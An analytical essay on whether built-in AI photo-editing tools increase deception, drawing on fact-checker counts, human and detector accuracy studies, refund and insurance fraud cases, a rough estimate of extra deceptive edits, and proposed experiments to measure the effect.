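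Built-in editing still makes deception easier mainly by sparing people the search for a separate tool. That search is a small obstacle, and removing it matters only for people it would have stopped.

### Why integration could matter more

The argument for blaming built-in editing starts with people who are only briefly tempted to deceive. Someone annoyed about a late parcel may be tempted for a few minutes to claim that the contents arrived broken, and may well tap an editing button in the app where they are already looking at the photo. Insurance Business' *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (2026) describes doctored photos and invented paperwork as "a few taps away".

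An edited photo also keeps the true detail that the camera recorded, which leaves fact-checkers fewer mistakes to find. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, relies heavily on such mistakes. With the University of Westminster, it analysed 112 of its articles about false claims in which AI played, or may have played, a part. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) reports that checkers pointed to visual or audio glitches in 68 of them, such as a soldier with three hands, and to details that contradicted known facts in 63. A fully generated street scene can contain many such mistakes. If a user adds smoke to a photo of a real street, the shop signs, parked cars and weather are all correct, and only the smoke can contain a mistake.

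Fact-checkers can often expose an edited picture, such as an altered press photograph, by finding the original online with a reverse image search. Dufour and colleagues found that fact checks of altered images showed the original less often in 2023, and suggested that this was partly because wholly generated images have no original to find. A private photo edited before anyone else sees it presents nearly the same problem, because the only original is on the user's phone.

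Small edits may also attract less suspicion. A picture of a burning building prompts people to look for other pictures and news reports, but few would think to check a picture of an empty pavement from which a bystander had been removed. The removal may also leave nothing visibly odd in the picture.

### Why it could matter less

Built-in editing tools often restrict what users can make and mark the results, but people planning a serious deception can use other tools. This argument is weaker when the vendor allows almost anything. The Verge's testers added wrecks and covered bodies to their photos using only Google's editor.

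A deceiver may not need an editing tool. To claim that a street is on fire, they can post a real photograph of a different fire with a false caption. This is free and leaves no trace of editing for a detector to find. Dufour and colleagues call this method a context manipulation, as opposed to a content manipulation, which changes the pixels.

Whether a false caption can replace an edit depends on the lie. A rumour about a riot in a distant city can use almost any picture of smoke. But a false refund claim has to show the jacket the shop sold, and a false insurance claim has to show the insured car. An old photograph from the internet won't work, so the claimant has to damage the object, find a damaged one like it, or edit the picture. Built-in editing should therefore make the most difference to lies about things the deceiver owns or has just photographed. These lies usually reach only a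 few people, so fact-checkers rarely see them.

### What fact-checkers have counted

AMMeBa is the largest attempt to sort misleading pictures by method. Google researchers and colleagues from fact-checking organisations had 83 trained raters classify the claims in 135,838 English-language fact checks. For the images, raters recorded whether the deception lay in the pixels, the context, or text written on the picture. They had to accept the fact checkers' findings, so they counted a picture as AI only if the fact checkers had identified it as AI.

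Of the three types of image deception, context manipulations were the most common throughout the study and content manipulations were the least common. AI images made up a tiny part of the content manipulations until 2023, when they rose quickly. By the end of the study they were nearly as common as ordinary photo manipulations ("photoshops").

The researchers stopped collecting data on 18 November 2023, five weeks after Google released Magic Editor on the Pixel 8. So the study describes the world before generative editing reached most phones. For what happened afterwards, the best breakdown by method comes from ImageWhisperer, a website that collects published fact checks and uses AI to sort them. ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* covers 3,876 claims from January to May 2026. These are its categories for photos and videos:

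| Type of claim | Number |
|---|---|
| Old photos or videos in a new context | 603 |
| Other photos or videos out of context | 521 |
| AI-generated images | 422 |
| AI-generated videos | 322 |
| Manipulated images | 206 |
| Deepfake videos | 136 |
| Manipulated videos | 37 |

The two context categories total 1,124 claims, and the five categories of generated or altered media total 1,123. The near-tie is a coincidence, and the AI sorting surely put some claims in the wrong category. ImageWhisperer may also count a viral fake several times if several organisations checked it, whereas AMMeBa's image figures exclude such repeats. Still, the gap that AMMeBa found seems to have closed. In 2023, most visual misinformation consisted of real pictures with false captions, but now only about half does.

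Little of this growth seems to come from photo editors. Of Full Fact's 112 cases, 66 were videos, many of them imitating a politician's voice or face, which photo-editing commands cannot do. The 46 images included invented meetings between public figures. A user could fake such a meeting by editing a real photo, but could do so just as easily with an image generator.

Watermarks give a little information about the tools. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues found some kind of mark in 36 of the 112 cases:

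| Mark | Cases |
|---|---|
| Google Gemini | 18, of which 13 were detectable only with SynthID |
| Grok | 4 |
| Sora | 3 |
| Runway, InShot and Unreal | 1 each |
| A written disclaimer or user name that didn't identify the tool | 8 |

Most of the named tools are AI generators. InShot, a popular video-editing app, is the closest on the list to everyday editing software. The method weakens this apparent evidence in the vendors' favour. Social networks usually strip Adobe's records, so a picture edited in Photoshop would rarely appear on the list.

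Trends over time don't show whether built-in editing makes deception easier either. At Full Fact, suspected or confirmed AI featured in 24 per cent of fact checks in the study period, up from 8 per cent a year earlier. In a survey of 1,294 fact checks by the Brazilian organisation Lupa, 81.2 per cent of the AI cases dated from January 2024 or later (Agência Brasil, 2026). Built-in tools spread in those years, but generators also became much better, and the figures can't separate the effects of the two.

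In Europe, the share of fact checks that concern AI content has recently been flat. The European Digital Media Observatory, a network of fact-checkers and researchers, reported a record in January 2026, when 252 of 1,605 fact checks, or 16 per cent, concerned AI content (EDMO, 2026). In September it was 235 of 1,525, or 15 per cent, according to EDMO's *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026). The flat share is only weak evidence that built-in editing is not flooding public debate with fakes, because Apple's new tools arrived only in mid-September and the share depends on which claims fact-checkers choose.

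None of these counts separates out real photographs that someone changed with a generative tool, though that distinction matters most for vendors of editing software. AMMeBa puts images that AI made "in whole or in part" into one category, and EDMO counts AI-created and AI-manipulated content together. In ImageWhisperer's list, a street photograph with added smoke could fall under either "AI-generated images" or "manipulated images".

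Individual cases show at least that altered photographs of real events can reach many people. In January 2026, US security forces shot a protester, Alex Pretti, in Minneapolis. A retired general who had led US Special Operations Command shared an AI-altered image of the shooting, and his post alone received more than nine million views, according to Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues.

### How well people spot an edited photo

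Several experiments have asked people to tell real photographs from AI pictures, but few have used AI-edited photographs. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) reports an exception, in which 153 people in ten countries viewed images one at a time and judged whether each was real or AI-edited.

The researchers showed two kinds of edited image. One was the normal output of inpainting software, which slightly changes the whole picture. For the other, called INP-X, they restored the original pixels everywhere outside the edited area.

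| Study | AI pictures | Correct on AI pictures | Correct on real photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Characterizing Photorealism* | Wholly generated | 76% | 74% |
| *AI-Generated Image Detectors* | Edited, normal output | 63.8% | 71.6% |
| *AI-Generated Image Detectors* | Edited, original pixels restored outside the edit | 56.2% | 71.6% |

The top row comes from *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025). People in both studies wrongly suspected about a quarter of the real photos, so the two groups were similarly suspicious. But they missed 24 per cent of wholly generated images and 44 per cent of carefully edited ones.

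The edited area was the same in both kinds of edit, so viewers seem to have unknowingly picked up on faint changes in the background. Accuracy on the normal edits with the least background change was 57.4 per cent, about the same as for INP-X. Restoring the original pixels outside the selection, which protects earlier watermarks, therefore also makes a deceptive edit harder to see.

This is only moderate support for the claim that edits are harder to spot than wholly generated pictures, because the studies used different pictures, people and models. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) tested 165 people on real photos and wholly generated Midjourney pictures, chosen to be difficult, and they averaged 54 per cent accuracy. Someone who generates ten pictures and posts the best one could do about as well as someone who edits a photo. *Can You Trust What You See?*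 (2026), a study of synthetic legal evidence, also cites a large cross-country study in which people often did no better than chance on images, audio and text.

All these participants knew that some pictures were fake. People scrolling through a feed mostly aren't checking for fakes, and if they did, they would wrongly suspect many genuine photos. If 10 of every 1,000 photos had a deceptive edit and viewers performed as they did on INP-X, they would suspect about 6 of the 10 edited photos and 281 of the 990 genuine ones, so about one suspicion in 51 would be right.

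Detection software also has difficulty with small edits. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) tested a detector on 400 images from two collections. One had 100 real and 100 generated pictures, and the other had 100 real photos and AI-edited versions of the same photos. The detector did better on the generated pictures than on the edited ones. It also gave each image a single score without showing which part had changed, so a moderator couldn't tell from the score whether the user had altered the building or a scrap of litter.

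False suspicion also harms people. Full Fact's *From AI videos to dodgy bar charts* reports that during Britain's 2026 elections, social media users asked whether AI had made a picture shared by the Scottish National Party's leader, John Swinney. The photo showed a real event, and the party said it had been "edited quickly" to lighten a billboard. In insurance, Sarah Durkin, director of investigation at the claims firm Woodgate & Clark, worries that genuine claim footage is being dismissed as AI (O'Hanlon, 2026, *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI*). Built-in editing tools contribute to this problem even if nobody uses them to lie, because millions of harmless edits give people a reason to doubt real pictures.

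### Refund and insurance claims

The clearest evidence of ordinary people using AI editing to deceive comes from Chinese online shopping. Some platforms let buyers claim a refund without returning the goods if a photo shows a fault. *用AI修图造假，问商户退款索赔？* (仝, 2026) describes buyers who used AI to add cracks to crockery, holes to clothes and mould to fresh food.

A man in Hengshan county, Hunan province, used AI to make good fruit look rotten, claimed refunds and then sold the fruit. In four months he did this with more than 100 orders, worth over 16,000 yuan in total. A court sentenced him to a year in prison for fraud, partly because he had previous convictions. The goods were worth around 160 yuan per order at most, so the fraud would have been much less profitable if he had spent an hour retouching images for each order instead of using a tool that makes a fake in moments.

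In a second Hunan case, a customer made 13 claims against a food company, which lost more than 7,000 yuan. The customer used AI-edited photos but also photographed mouldy items and passed them off as the company's products. Police detained the customer on suspicion of extortion. The real mould suggests that this person would have cheated without editing software.

*AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？* (肖, 2026) describes a case in which the tool seems more likely to have made the difference. A customer wanted a refund on clothing that didn't fit, and the seller, Li Ran, agreed on the condition that the customer cut the garment up. The customer sent a photo of the damage, but Li noticed that the cut edges were too regular and that the bow and the pattern had disappeared. When Li listed the errors, the customer gave up, then applied again the next day, and the platform paid. Someone who wanted to keep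 both a badly fitting garment and the money was probably acting on impulse. Cutting the garment would have been almost as quick as editing a photo, but it would have ruined the clothes.

Neither report names the programs used, so the edits could have come from a phone's photo app, a chatbot or something else. The cases also overrepresent bad fakes, and nobody knows how many better ones succeeded. Li caught the customer because the picture was poor, and another seller recognised a fake photo of mouldy beef from its garbled Chinese characters.

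The reports show that the quality of a fake often matters less than how platforms handle it. Platforms sometimes paid automatically even after the seller had proved the photo false. A lawyer quoted by 肖 pointed out that platforms often compress uploaded pictures, which can destroy the original file information. Even if the buyer's editor had written a Content Credential, the seller might therefore never have received it.

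O’Hanlon (2026), in *Aviva stops ‘record levels of claims fraud’ as AI is abused*, writes that the British insurer Aviva stopped record levels of claims fraud in 2025 and that fraudsters were increasingly using AI-generated images and documents. The record may partly reflect better detection. The article also groups images with documents, and forging a repair bill need not involve photo editing.

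### Estimating the extra deceptions

A simple formula shows which unknown matters most:

extra deceptive edits = U × d × n

Suppose 100 million people have a built-in generative editing tool and one in 1,000 of them uses it to make one deceptive edit a year. These figures are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic. They give 100,000 deceptive edits a year, but the tool would have caused all of them only if none of those people would have used another tool instead.

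Some of these edits will fail because a mark exposes them. In 13 of 112 cases, fact-checkers at Full Fact found a mark that only a SynthID detector could read, so 10 per cent is a reasonable rough estimate of the share exposed this way. That is probably too high for photo edits, since a small edit may leave no readable watermark and a refund clerk is unlikely to look for one.

| Share who wouldn't have used another tool (n) | Extra deceptive edits | Still unexposed after marks | Net change if everyone else switches from an unmarked tool |
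|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,000 | 1,800 | −8,000 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 0 |
| 50% | 50,000 | 45,000 | +40,000 |
| 90% | 90,000 | 81,000 | +80,000 |

The last column accounts for people who would have deceived anyway. If n is 2 per cent, 98,000 of the edits would have happened without the embedded tool. If the people making them now use it instead of a program that leaves no marks, marks expose 9,800 of those edits, more than the 1,800 new edits that go undetected. In general, if the alternatives leave no marks, an embedded tool increases undetected deception only when n is larger than the share of edits that marks expose.

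That supports putting well-marked editing in the default app, but the column makes the vendors look better than they should. The people most likely to care about marks won't switch, so the embedded tool changes nothing for them and the third column is the better guide. Even in that column, the result ranges from 1,800 to 81,000 depending on n, and a much better marking system that exposed 30 per cent of edits would reduce the figure in any row by less than a quarter.

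The share of fakes that wouldn't exist without the built-in tool must differ between kinds of deceiver. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 fakes come from determined deceivers, such as political propagandists, and only 2 per cent of those depend on the tool. The other 90,000 come from casual deceivers, who wouldn't have made 40 per cent of them without it. The tool is then responsible for 200 determined fakes and 36,000 casual ones, about 36 per cent of the total.

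If each determined fake reaches 1,000 people and each casual fake reaches one, such as a shop assistant, the extra edits get 236,000 of about 10.1 million views, or 2.3 per cent. On these assumptions, built-in editing adds many small frauds, which can still cost sellers money, but hardly affects what the public sees.

AMMeBa provides weak evidence that AI images mostly replaced other fakes in public misinformation, at least in 2023. AI images surged that year, but the proportion of misleading claims that relied on images didn't rise with them. However, videos made up a growing share of misleading claims at the same time, which could have hidden an increase in misleading images.

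The evidence supports a limited version of the case against embedded tools. People find carefully edited photos hard to recognise, and buyers already use AI edits for small frauds. But the evidence doesn't show that Photoshop or a phone's photo app has increased the number of deceptions, and most of the widely shared fakes that fact-checkers describe seem to come from other tools. I think n is high for impulsive lies about one's own belongings and low for propaganda, but I base this mostly on reasoning about effort.

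### How to measure the missing share

An experiment could measure n directly. Researchers would sell each participant a mug through a small online shop, offering a refund to anyone who sends a photo of it broken. They would randomly assign each participant a phone whose photo app has either no generative editing, a removal tool alone, or a text box that can add anything. Participants could still use any other program. Afterwards, the researchers would ask for the mugs back to distinguish false claims from real breakages.

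If 2 per cent of people without built-in editing sent a fake and 3 per cent of those with the text box did, the tool would account for one in three fakes in the text-box group, so n would be about 33 per cent. The researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group to detect that difference reliably. They could also add a group whose app warns that it records AI edits, to test whether marks deter people. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues point out that few members of the public understand or use provenance systems, so an unannounced mark probably deters hardly anyone.

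Retailers and insurers could also use data they already have to study whether built-in editing leads to more false claims. Vendors release editing features to some phones and countries before others, as Google did when it brought conversational editing to the US before India. An insurer could compare false claims before and after a release, from phones that received the feature and phones that didn't. It would have to inspect a random sample of the damaged items, because otherwise it would count only the fakes that were bad enough to notice.

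To test whether edited photos arouse less suspicion than generated pictures, a study should have the same people judge real photos, lightly edited versions of them, and wholly generated scenes of the same places. The pictures should appear with captions in an ordinary feed, and the researchers should ask about the events without mentioning AI until the end.

None of these studies would provide much evidence about political fakes, because so few people make them that a sample of a few thousand would include at most a handful. To study those fakes, fact-checkers could start recording whether AI changed a real photograph or generated the whole picture and, when an identifying mark survives, which program was used.
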